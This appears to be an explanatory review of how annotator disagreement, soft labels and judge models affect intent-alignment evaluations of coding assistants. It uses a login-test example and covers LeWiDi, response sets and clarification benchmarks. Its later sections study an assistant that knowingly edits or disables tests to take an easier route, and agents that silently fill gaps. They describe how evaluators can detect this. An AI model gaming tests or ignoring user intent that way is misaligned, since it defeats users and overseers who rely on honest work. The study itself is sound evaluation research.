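In Task A, a system predicted the distribution of labels on each item, and the organisers measured how far the prediction was from the actual votes. In Task B, it predicted what each named annotator had said. For irony and inference, the Task B score is an error rate. A system that predicted A for all ten annotators of the login item would get four wrong and score 0.4. For the two rating scales, the score is the average distance from the annotator's rating, as a fraction of the scale. If someone rated a reply 3 for sarcasm, a prediction of 5 scores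 2/5, or 0.4, and a prediction of 4 scores 0.2. The organisers wanted near misses to count as smaller errors, whereas an ordinary error rate counts all wrong predictions equally.

The table compares the overall winner, Opt-ICL, with a baseline that gave every item the most common distribution or label in the training data. Lower scores are better, and they are comparable only within a dataset and task.

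| Dataset | Task A, baseline | Task A, Opt-ICL | Task B, baseline | Task B, Opt-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.362 | 0.119 |
| Inference | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.345 | 0.270 |

The gains in Task B were largest on paraphrases, where the same four people rated every item. A much smaller model from another team did even better on that dataset (0.080) and on inference (0.124), which also had only four annotators. On irony, which had 506 annotators, Opt-ICL got 29% of individual labels wrong, compared with 32% for the baseline, and no other team beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

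Opt-ICL is a fine-tuned language model whose prompt contains as many of an annotator's past labels as will fit. Those labels accounted for much of its success, while the annotator's age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. The second-place team did no training for its winning entries. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed general-purpose models ten of an annotator's past labels and asked for the next one. One of the four paraphrase annotators used the rating 0 far more than the others, and the models copied this. Copying someone's habits in using the scale lowers the error but takes no insight into how that person reads a sentence.

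The same models often predicted full agreement when people disagreed. In one irony item, someone reminisces about old coins and the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" Most annotators called the reply ironic, but it looks like a simple question, and the models tended to predict unanimous votes in such cases. The login message also looks simple, so a model with this weakness might well predict ten votes for A.

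The three best teams overall predicted individual annotators' judgments first and then counted the predictions up into a distribution. This suggests that modelling individuals helps to predict the group but isn't necessary. On irony, a team that used no explicit information about annotators tied with Opt-ICL for first place in Task A.

Another entry used more computation to try to improve predictions. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* had a reasoning model predict each distribution ten times. Averaging the ten predictions reduced the distance on the sarcasm training data from 1.00 to 0.91. Having a second model grade the reasoning step by step, and keeping the prediction with the best grades, gave 1.01. Always picking the closest of the ten would have given 0.51, so the ten did include better predictions. Grading steps works in mathematics, where a wrong answer usually contains a wrong step,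 but sensible reasoning can still lead to a wrong prediction that everyone will find a reply sincere.

### Whether reasoning helps

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, studied this more systematically with ten language models in five pairs. Both models in a pair came from the same base model, but developers had trained one on human feedback about its answers and the other to reason at length about problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The models predicted what share of annotators would say yes on five datasets, covering hate speech, three groups of emotions and which of two chatbot responses is better.

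On items where at least a third of annotators had dissented, the models trained on checkable answers did better than their counterparts trained on human feedback in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Longer reasoning didn't significantly help the models trained on checkable answers, but asking the models trained on human feedback to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. On random samples of items, the results for the models trained on checkable answers were mixed.

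The averages qualify this a little. With no examples in the prompt, the predicted share was off by 21 percentage points for human-feedback models reasoning step by step, 26 for human-feedback models answering directly, and 25 for models trained on checkable answers. With five examples, the errors were 24, 24 and 26 points, respectively. The models trained on checkable answers therefore did worse than the step-by-step models in both cases, but worse than the models answering directly only when given five examples.

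All these errors are large. The true share on these items was always between one third and two thirds, so a program that answered "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17 points, though it would do badly on ordinary items, where most people agree. The models often treated the items as uncontested. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a pair's predictions diverged. In 85% of them, the model trained on checkable answers reasoned as if all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the other model's reasoning covered how people with different backgrounds might respond. An assistant that reasoned like the first model about the login message would find the most defensible reading and predict that everyone would share it.

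Small models trained on thousands of human votes beat all the language models on the emotion datasets. Results were mixed on the chatbot response dataset, which is the closest to judging whether an assistant did what someone wanted. On heavily contested pairs of responses, the small models' predicted shares were off by 9 and 11 percentage points, against 18 for the best language model. But on random pairs, no model predicted disagreement very well. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was at most 0.02 for the small models and 0.23 for the best language model.

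The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, and tests on later models have given mixed results. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times each. The correlation between the entropy of a model's labels and the entropy of the human votes was between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for an older, much smaller model trained on such votes. But the two commercial models are their makers' smaller ones, and repeated sampling probably understates how well they can predict disagreement. In over 90% of comparisons in the study by Ni and colleagues, asking a model to state a percentage matched the votes more closely than sampling its answers.

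Two other studies found that models more often express uncertainty or give differing answers where people disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models' average agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones, and the models also disagreed with one another more on texts that divided people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often on questions that split three human annotators. Comparing several models' readings of a message may therefore be an inexpensive way to find contested items, even if their answers don't reproduce the human vote shares.

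### When annotators are new or inconsistent

Every annotator in the LeWiDi-2025 test data also appeared in the training data. The organisers acknowledge that this doesn't test whether a model can predict the labels of people who were not in the training data, and results elsewhere are discouraging. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), models given annotators' identities, demographic details or both predicted the ratings of unseen people hardly better than a model given only the text. An annotator's identity doesn't help if the model has no labels from that person. Demographic details could have helped in principle, but the models had learned very little from them that applied to new people.

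Perspectivist models can also do badly with annotators they were trained on. In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) gave each annotator a separate output layer and derived soft labels from the results. On all four of the task's datasets, these labels matched the annotators' votes less closely than those from an ordinary model with a single output. One of the largest gaps was on a set of tweets with more than 800 annotators, many of whom had labelled too few items for the model to learn their habits.

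Vitsakis and colleagues still prefer perspectivist models because a soft label doesn't record who dissented. If two of ten annotators call a post hateful and both belong to the group it attacks, a decision-maker may want to give their view more weight. This matters less for intent, where annotators have no stake in the answer. But knowing who gave each label is still useful if the builder has some first-party labels, because the builder can then check whose readings usually match the user's.

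Perspectivist models are built on the assumption that annotators differ in stable ways. Yung and colleagues tested them on a task whose difficulty causes much of the disagreement. Annotators decided how two neighbouring sentences relate, for example whether one gives the reason for the other or contrasts with it. With five broad categories, a model with annotator embeddings predicted individual labels with 84% accuracy, compared with 46% for a soft-label model that made the same prediction for every annotator. With 17 finer categories, the figures were 44% and 29%.

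The embedding model was still better at predicting individual labels, but it no longer predicted the group's votes well. When Yung and colleagues averaged its predictions over the ten annotators of each item, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the actual votes was 0.45 with 17 categories, compared with 0.27 for the soft-label model and 0.37 for a model trained on majority labels. The version with a separate output layer for each annotator was much less accurate on individual labels, at 10%.

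The model went wrong with two annotators who often chose "no relation". They tended to choose it when a passage was hard to interpret, and the model couldn't predict when that would happen. At first, their choices had looked like a settled preference. The person who chose C on the login item may also have picked "switch the tests off" because nothing else seemed clearly right. A model that recorded this as a preference for switching off tests would make bad predictions about that person.

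*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most methods treat the annotator as the main source of disagreement. They rarely represent the wording of the instructions, the set of labels or the order of the items. If the annotators of the login item disagreed because they understood the question differently, such a method would attribute their disagreement to their personalities.

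### Predicting what one user wants

Even a perfect perspectivist model of the ten annotators would predict only what each of them thinks the user meant, and the user isn't one of them. It would predict the same six As, three Bs and one C for every developer who sends the login message with the same context, even if those developers meant different things.

The technique could be applied to users instead, if an assistant kept a record of what each user turned out to want. In LeWiDi-2025, past labels succeeded and demographic details failed, which suggests that a few of a user's own earlier clarifications would be more useful than knowing their age or job. A simple way to use them is to count the soft label as ten earlier requests and add the user's real ones. Suppose this developer has made ten similar requests, and wanted the tests updated in eight cases and the code repaired in two. The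 estimate for A is then (6 + 2) / 20, or 0.40, and for B it is (3 + 8) / 20, or 0.55, so B becomes the more likely meaning. After only one earlier request, for updated tests, the estimates would be 0.55 for A and 0.36 for B, which is still close to the annotators' votes.

How much weight the soft label should get depends on how much users differ from one another and how well annotators understand those users, and measuring either requires first-party labels. We also have less reason to expect consistency from users than from annotators, because a developer's wishes change with the project and the deadline, while each annotator in LeWiDi-2025 answered the same kind of question many times under the same instructions. For example, a developer who has wanted the tests updated eight times may still want them disabled twenty minutes before a demo.

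For a new user, the predicted spread of readings may be more useful than the most likely one. The assistant can't determine from a prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) which reading this developer had in mind, but the spread suggests that a short question is worth the interruption. A model trained for this purpose needs a high entropy correlation above all, so its builders should plan for at least 20 votes per training item instead of the usual three to five.

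## Asking annotators for every reasonable reading, and checking judge models

Most of the votes discussed so far are forced choices, where the annotator had to pick one answer. An annotator who picks A but finds B an equally reasonable reading of the login message casts the same vote as one who thinks only A makes sense. To tell the two apart, a benchmark's builder can ask each annotator for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable.

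Response sets are particularly useful for checking judge models, the language models that many evaluators use instead of people to grade other models' output. Evaluators usually check a judge by comparing its answers with people's. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this comparison can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge when people and judges must each pick a single answer, because they may pick differently among answers they all find reasonable.

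According to an earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an item can have several reasonable answers either because it gives too little context to infer the speaker's intent or because the question contains a poorly defined concept. The login item has both problems.

### How response sets turn into votes

In the model that Guerdan and colleagues propose, each annotator has a response set they would stand by after careful thought. They may make a mistake, such as overlooking a reading, and so end up with a different set. If that set contains more than one answer, they then have to choose. In symbols:

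O = F × E × θ

Here θ gives the share of annotators with each considered response set. E gives the probability that someone with one set will report another by mistake, F gives the probability of choosing each answer from each reported set, and O gives the resulting vote shares.

This example uses the login item without option C and assumes for now that nobody makes mistakes. In it, 40% of annotators find only A reasonable, 10% find only B reasonable, and 50% accept both. If the people who accept both pick A 80% of the time, A gets 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.80 of the votes and B gets 0.20.

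Suppose a judge model, sampled many times, has the same response sets but picks B 80% of the time when it accepts both readings. Its answers split 50/50, so it appears to disagree with people, even though it finds each reading reasonable as often as they do. This B-leaning judge differs from a strict judge, which accepts only A in 80% of its runs, only B in the other 20%, and never both.

| | Votes for A and B | Accepts A | Accepts B |
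|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80/20 | 90% | 60% |
| B-leaning judge | 50/50 | 90% | 60% |
| Strict judge | 80/20 | 80% | 20% |

The strict judge matches people's votes perfectly, while the B-leaning judge's votes differ from theirs by a total variation of 0.30. The order reverses for acceptance rates, which Guerdan and colleagues compare by adding up the squared differences for each item and averaging over items. For this item, the result is 0 for the B-leaning judge, which matches people perfectly, and 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17 for the strict judge.

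Suppose an assistant responds to the login message by updating the tests, and the evaluator passes any action based on a reading that at least half of people accept. People and the B-leaning judge would pass the assistant, but the strict judge would fail it.

Collecting more votes wouldn't reveal the problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that votes determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning annotators have a separate option for every possible response set. Even if we knew that people who accept both readings pick A 80% of the time, an 80/20 vote could come from the shares above, from nobody accepting both, or from everybody accepting both.

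Mistakes can also be hard to see in the votes. If one in ten of the people who would accept both readings overlooks B, the vote barely changes, from 80/20 to 81/19, but the acceptance rate for B falls from 60% to 55%.

The model assumes that everyone with the same response set for an item is equally likely to make a given mistake or choice. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators may differ. For example, the engineer who distrusts tests would probably pick B whenever both readings seemed reasonable.

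### Choosing a judge by forced choices or response sets

Guerdan and colleagues tested 9 commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They used each measure of agreement with people to select a judge, then checked how well that judge decided which outputs to filter out and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

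The 31% is the largest loss, not a typical one. In a preprint of the paper, which covered eight models, choosing a judge by Cohen's kappa sometimes yielded the one that was also best at the task. In other cases the loss was severe. When the task was to rate the fluency of summaries, the judge chosen by one forced-choice measure misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best judge did.

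A more important limitation is that Guerdan and colleagues simulated the response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed that some fraction β of the people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and repeated the analysis for a range of values of β. In the two-option example, half of the people who voted for A would also accept B, so β is 0.5 and the acceptance rate for B is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60.

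The range of β values came from the judges, which had given both kinds of answer. On the fluency task, β ranged from 0.1 for one judge to 0.53 for another. The experiments are therefore good evidence that judges differ in how they choose among reasonable answers. They also show that these differences would distort the selection of judges if people accept several answers about as often as judges do, but it is unknown how often people do so on these tasks.

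The comparison also favours response sets because Guerdan and colleagues defined success at both jobs by acceptance rates. They argue that whoever uses the judge should decide how to treat borderline cases. A content moderator, for instance, may want to remove anything that is toxic on one reasonable reading, but forced choices leave that decision to the annotators' habits. This argument works well for intent, because an evaluator could accept a less popular reading if the resulting action is easy to undo, but require almost everyone to accept a reading that leads an assistant to delete files.

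In the preprint's results, forced-choice measures based on a single gold label, such as kappa and the simple match rate, selected poor judges even when β was small. Another forced-choice measure, KL divergence from people's vote shares to the judge's, did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

### Recommendations and their costs

Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying a task where possible. For a yes-or-no question, a builder can add "maybe" and tell annotators to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. This becomes impractical with many answers because the number of possible response sets grows quickly, from seven for the login item's three options to 1,023 for an item with ten. For items with many options, the builder can let annotators tick every reasonable answer and compare acceptance rates.

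Builders who already have forced-choice votes can collect both kinds of answer on a small subset to estimate β. In the experiments, a subset of 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as full response sets. But the simulation gave every item in a task the same β, and β probably varies across real requests. Many people who choose A for the login message might also accept B, while few people would see a second reasonable reading of "Rename this file to login.py". The subset should therefore include many kinds of request, with a separate estimate for each kind if there are enough ratings.

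If only votes are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend measures that keep each label's share of the votes. They favour KL divergence in the preprint but recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence in the documentation for their code. The choice between the two probably matters less than avoiding majority labels.

Comparing acceptance rates takes no extra computing, but collecting them may take more of the annotators' time. The documentation suggests that response sets could be quicker for simple questions, because annotators don't have to choose between close options, and slower for questions with many options. It gives no timings.

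A more serious problem is that annotators may accept too many readings. Almost any reading of a short message is conceivable, and ticking every box takes little thought. Forced choices do hide uncertainty instead of removing it, as the documentation points out, but that doesn't help when annotators tick every box out of laziness. The documentation also claims that judges' rankings stay stable even when people give response sets hastily, but the proof in the preprint supports this only when annotators' mistakes don't favour the worse judge. The simulations met that condition because the judges in them differed from people at random.

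When some annotators tick every box, the evaluation favours permissive judges. Suppose careful annotators accept readings A, B and C of the login item at rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. A careful judge matches these rates exactly, while a permissive judge accepts the readings at rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. If 30% of annotators tick everything, the measured rates rise to 0.93, 0.72 and 0.37. The total squared error is then 0.09 for the careful judge and 0.05 for the permissive one, so the evaluator would select the permissive judge.

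Builders can catch some of this by including an option that no sensible reader would accept, such as deleting the login page. They should also explain what counts as reasonable, for example a reading the annotator would not be surprised to learn the user had meant. They can also ask for the most likely reading, since a response set doesn't rank the readings it contains.

To check a judge that grades coding assistants, an evaluator could take a varied sample of requests and show each conversation to annotators and the judge, stopping before the assistant starts work. The annotators and the judge would each give the reading they think most likely and any others they find reasonable. Hiding the assistant's work keeps its own account of the request from influencing these readings. The evaluator could then show the judge the finished work and check whether its grades are consistent with the readings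 it had accepted. If the judge had accepted a reading that called for updating the tests but failed every assistant that updated them, it would need a clearer prompt or replacing.

### When a judge can replace an annotator

Even the best available judge may be worse than a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

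1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate what fraction of the remaining annotators agree with the judge, and what fraction agree with the person left out.
2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge beats the person if its own figure is significantly higher than what remains.
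4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

If the judge answers A on the login item, it ties with each person who chose A, because five of the other nine annotators agree with both of them. It beats each person who chose B six to two, and the one who chose C six to none. If the judge instead answers B because it correctly understood the user, it loses five to three to each of the six people who chose A. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the answers are categories, a judge that always gives the majority answer gets the best possible score. The test is therefore biased towards the majority reading, as a majority-vote gold label is.

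On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompting method. The exception was a dataset in which experts compared two conversations, each between a user and a different model, which is close to grading an assistant. That result is weak evidence against the models because each item had only about two annotators, so leaving one out usually left just one other person to compare the judge and the annotator with. On another dataset, about emotional support for queer youth, every model failed on four of ten aspects. The aspects that models did poorly on often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context, as judging intent often does. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

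*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement (1 minus Krippendorff's alpha) may rise by at most 10%. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.50, the mixed panel's alpha must be far enough above 0.45 to rule out chance.

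Omar and colleagues tested 18 judge models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompting technique. The 47% may be slightly too high, because trying several prompts gives a judge several chances to pass by luck.

This test also favors judges that choose the majority reading. On the login item, replacing one person in a panel of three with a judge that always answers A raises average pairwise agreement from 46% to 55%. Omar and colleagues say that their test covers only the signal annotators share, and that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators. They suggest testing the judge separately within each group if the views of different groups matter.

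The original test also has trouble with contested items. Calderon and colleagues note that a judge is less likely to pass when annotators disagree a lot, and they regard this as a useful warning about unclear guidelines or unsuitable annotators. But annotators may disagree about a request like the login message because it supports several readings, and in that case the judge's failure doesn't show that its reading was unreasonable.

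An evaluator could make the original test fairer to minority readings by using response sets in the first step. The judge's score on an item would be the fraction of remaining annotators who accept its answer. In the two-option example, answering B would score about 0.6 instead of 0.2.

Even with that change, a judge could pass by sharing the annotators' mistakes, since neither test compares it with the user. For example, a judge good enough to replace one of the assessors in the search study by Verberne and colleagues could still often be wrong about what the searchers wanted. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of their test that uses a single expert as the standard. A benchmark with some first-party labels could use the user instead of the expert, and test whether the judge matches users at least as often as human annotators do.

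### When a model writes the gold labels

Some benchmark builders use language models to produce the gold labels. *OmniToM*, for example, contains 22,343 belief propositions with seven labels each, or 156,401 labels, which would have been very expensive to produce by hand. It uses 916 stories from ToMBench. People annotated 21 of them, three from each of seven categories. Developing these annotations and the labelling scheme took more than 1,000 hours of human work. The builders then compared candidate models with the human annotations, using GPT-5 to judge whether a model had found the same beliefs as the people. They selected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which annotated the other 895 stories.

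This is a sensible use of limited human effort, but 21 stories is a small sample. At the benchmark's average of 25 propositions per story, the human annotations would cover about 75 propositions per category, and propositions from the same story aren't independent. If Claude mislabelled one unusual kind of persuasion story, the three persuasion stories in the sample might well not include an example.

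Comparing a model with one label per dimension also can't distinguish a wrong label from a second reasonable one. The scheme gives each belief a single context, which can be deceptive, temporal, counterfactual or neutral. Suppose Alice secretly moves a ball while Bob is away, hoping to fool him. Bob's belief about where the ball is could count as temporal, because it is out of date, or as deceptive, because of Alice's trick. If the human annotators usually chose "temporal", the selection would favour a model that did the same, and that model would then repeat this choice across the benchmark. Another model that usually chose "deceptive" would lose marks each time, even if it understood the stories equally well.

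Some of the errors *OmniToM* reports could have this cause. The best model labelled beliefs with 86% accuracy, and models had particular trouble judging whether a belief was private, shared or public. *OmniToM* concludes that models struggle to track what each character knows. This is plausible, because models also did worse at extracting beliefs when they had to assign facts to particular characters. But if a story has only two characters and both know a fact, "shared" and "public" might both be reasonable labels. To measure this, several people could mark every label they would accept for a few hundred beliefs drawn at random from the 895 stories.

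## How each way of labelling changes an intent-alignment evaluation

A test of intent alignment grades what an assistant does, so the harm from acting on a wrong reading matters as well as the chance of being wrong. If an assistant rewrites login code that already worked, the developer loses some time undoing it. If it switches off the tests for a login page that rejects every password, the developer may not notice the fault until customers can't log in. The assistant can also take an action that isn't among the annotators' options, such as asking the user what they meant.

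### When asking beats the likeliest reading

Suppose that repairing the code (reading A) is worth 1 to the login user if that is what they wanted and −2 if it isn't, because they have to notice the change and reverse it just before a demo. Asking "Should I fix the code or update the tests?" is worth 0.7. The assistant then does the right thing, but the user has had to stop and answer. If p is the probability that the user meant A:

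value of acting on A = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

At p = 0.6, acting is worth −0.2, so the assistant should ask. Acting becomes as good as asking when 3p − 2 = 0.7, which gives p = 0.9. If a wrong act costs nothing, perhaps because the assistant works on a copy that the user can throw away, acting is worth p and the break-even point falls to 0.7. In general, if a right act is worth g, a wrong act costs c and a question is worth q:

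break-even probability = (q + c) / (g + c)

A vote share of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60% chance that the user meant A, and here the difference can change the decision. If there is no penalty for a wrong act, the assistant should ask at a probability of 0.6 but act if the true probability is 0.78. If the penalty is 2, asking is still better at 0.78, because acting is worth only 0.34.

Robotics researchers use the same reasoning. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) sets the threshold for asking for help at the point where acting and asking have equal expected penalties. *CATWAY* (2026) adds the option of refusing and penalizes mistakes differently, with 5 for executing an ambiguous command, 20 for executing an unsafe one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. Under these penalties, a robot that is unsure whether a command is clear or ambiguous should execute it only if it is at least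 83% sure that the command is clear. If the command might instead be unsafe, the threshold rises to about 95%.

Using one confidence threshold for all requests is therefore a mistake. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a more general analysis. A coding assistant, for example, should need more confidence to switch off tests than to edit a file it can restore.

People seem to decide when to ask in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) found that whether people asked a clarifying question depended on the combination of how uncertain they were and how bad a wrong action would be. A model based on expected regret explained their choices better than versions that left out either factor. The experiments did not vary how burdensome asking was, so they don't show how much interruption people will accept.

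### What happens to the question when A is the gold label

With A as the gold label, an assistant that repairs the code scores 1. One that asks the user a question scores 0, the same as one that switches off the tests. Soft labels alone don't solve this. Repairing the code scores 0.6, and asking still scores 0 because no annotator voted for it.

The way of labelling can have a large effect on a whole benchmark's results. Suppose that half of 100 requests are clear, with 98% of users meaning the leading reading, and half are like the login message, where 60% do. For simplicity, suppose also that annotators' votes match what users meant. The last column uses the payoffs above, with a penalty of 2 for a wrong act.

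| What the assistant does | Score against majority labels | Score against vote shares | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts on the leading reading | 100 | 79 | 37 |
| Acts on clear requests and asks about the rest | 50 | 49 | 82 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The assistant that scores best on both kinds of label is the worst for users. Always asking isn't the best policy either, because acting on a clear request is worth 0.94 and asking a question is worth only 0.7.

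To fix this, a builder has to give questions a value, and *AM-Bench* (2026) has a practical way of estimating it. When an agent asks for information it needs, the benchmark gives that run the average score of three runs by the same agent with full instructions. If a coding assistant does the job in 90% of runs with full instructions, a question scores 0.9, from which an evaluator could subtract something for the interruption. This assumes that the question would have obtained the missing information, so a vague "Can you tell me more?" could score as much as a precise question about the tests.

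### The four approaches compared

The table shows what each way of handling disagreement implies for an evaluation of assistants, if the builder adds no separate value for questions.

| Approach | Behaviour it rewards | Users who lose out | What a low score can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Acting on the most common reading | Those who meant something less common, or hadn't decided | The assistant misread the request, chose a minority reading or asked a question |
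| Soft labels | Giving each reading the probability that annotators' votes suggest | Those whose meaning most annotators miss | The assistant is too sure or too unsure, or the panel was small |
| Learning from disagreement | Predicting how people will divide over a request, or how one person will read it | New users, and users unlike the annotators | The model predicts people badly, or the annotators are inconsistent |
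| Agreement statistics | Nothing directly, but doing well on clear requests if builders drop items with low agreement | Those who send ambiguous requests, which disappear from the test | Annotators disagreed, which says nothing about the assistant |

Soft labels are suited to grading what an assistant believes about a request, but its actions should not follow the same distribution. An assistant that repaired the code for 60% of login users, updated the tests for 30% and switched them off for 10% would match the votes perfectly. If users' wishes split the same way, it would do what the user wanted only 46% of the time. With a right act scoring 1 and a wrong act scoring −2, its average score would be −0.62, which is worse than the −0.2 from always repairing the code.

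Learning from disagreement is the most useful of the four for deciding when to ask, because it can give an estimate for a message that nobody has labelled. An evaluator still has to set the penalties for asking and for acting on the wrong reading. A model that correctly predicts a split of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gains no credit by asking if its grader gives credit only for acting on A.

### Misreading a user and disregarding one

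An assistant that updates the tests when the user wanted the code fixed may have misread the request or knowingly taken an easier route, and only the second is a failure of intent alignment. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies the term "misaligned behavior" to actions based on a wrong assumption about an unclear request. This usage is reasonable when the goal is to prevent damage, but it puts honest misreadings and deliberate shortcuts in the same category.

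A contested item can't separate them because a well-meaning assistant would often make the same choice. Suppose an evaluator thinks beforehand that there is a 5% chance the assistant will take the easy route whatever the user wants. Otherwise it acts on its own reading, which is B 30% of the time on a contested message and 2% of the time on a clear request for a repair. After seeing it update the tests, the evaluator should raise the 5% to

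0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 15%

for the contested message, and to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 72%

for the clear one. Even on the clear request, the assistant might have tried to repair the code and failed.

Evaluators can learn more by asking the assistant what the user wants in a separate run, before any work begins, and comparing its answer with what it does. *DelegationBench* (2026) made a similar comparison on 156 invented scenarios. Every model tested stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging a proposed action, so models don't always apply a judgement they can make. An agent in the middle of a task may never consider whether to ask, so the gap needn't reflect disregard. Part of the gap could also come from the format, since the benchmark's scores changed with the wording of the question.

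Records of an agent's work can show whether it noticed that a question was missing details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed details from questions given to three research agents, which search for documents and write long reports, then examined whether the agents recognised the gap and what they did about it. The agents often failed to notice it, and when they did, they often carried on without asking.

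An agent that notices a gap and silently fills it with its own guess is closer to disregarding the user than one that never noticed the gap. But some users would prefer a sensible guess to an interruption, and these agents had tools for searching and reading but no dedicated tool for asking the user questions. Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a model's choice, so evaluators shouldn't rely on it alone.

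An evaluator can get better evidence by changing the situation and seeing what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant edits the tests in 30 of 100 runs with the original login message. The evaluator then adds, "The tests are right. Fix the code." If the edits stop, the assistant had probably been misreading the message. If it still edits the tests in 25 runs, misreading is a poor explanation, but the assistant may be unable to fix the code. The evaluator can check this by locking the test files. If the assistant then repairs the code in 95 of 100 runs, it could have done so all along, and it probably edited the tests because that was easier.

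The evaluator can also vary how hard the repair is while keeping the message the same. If the assistant edits the tests more often as the repair gets harder, the effort required seems to influence its choice. The evaluator should remove the deadline from the message for this test, because a user with a demo in twenty minutes might prefer a stopgap to a long repair.

### Diverging preferences in reward models and judges

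Companies train assistants partly on people's comparisons of pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict which response people prefer, and training then pushes the assistant towards responses with high predicted rewards. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when people disagree. In two datasets with several annotators per pair, preferences diverged on 39% and 24% of pairs.

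They coded a sample of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. An underspecified task was a cause in 20% of the sample from one dataset and 22% from the other. For example, the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" led one model to describe itself as a database and another to display a command prompt. Differences over how long a response should be were about twice as common, at 38% and 44%. Preference data therefore contain some information about how people read requests, but an evaluator who used them as labels of intent would mostly measure taste.

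Standard reward models barely registered the disagreement. They usually learn a single reward r for each response, and the predicted chance that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

A model that recognised a divided pair would give the two responses similar rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap in rewards distinguished strongly divided pairs from pairs on which people agreed. Standard models scored between 40% and 49%, below the 50% expected by chance. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label didn't help. Reward models that predicted a spread of rewards for each response scored between 58% and 65% with the researchers' own methods. This is an improvement, but a system that relied on the gap to decide when to ask would still make many mistakes.

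Judge models also often picked a winner when annotators disagreed. On one dataset, a judge did so for 74% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. On the other, the figures were 57% and 65%. Picking a winner isn't necessarily wrong when three of four annotators prefer that response. It is more worrying that the judge scored requests for clarification lower than responses that covered several readings. On a set of underspecified prompts, the averages were 6.94 and 8.48 out of 10.

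The two groups of responses may have differed in other ways, and the models involved are now old. When a written answer is enough, covering several readings may also serve the user better. A coding assistant is less able to do this, since it can't both rewrite the tests and leave them alone. An evaluator who used this chat judge on coding tasks would penalise the behaviour that the login user needs.

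Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks that use judge models. This would stop judges from penalising questions unfairly, but the benchmark would no longer test how assistants handle contested requests. Moving those prompts to a separate part of the benchmark with its own scoring would be better.

### Benchmarks of clarifying questions

Several benchmarks from 2026 directly test whether an agent asks for clarification. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 programming and database tasks. Trained annotators put three to five gaps in each task, in the form of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. For example, one task refers to "quick" pit stops in motor races without defining quick. The agent has a tool for asking a simulated person, who answers only questions about one of the gaps.

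Ask-F1 scores an agent's questions by combining precision (the share of questions that address a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps resolved). An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, scores only 14.5%.

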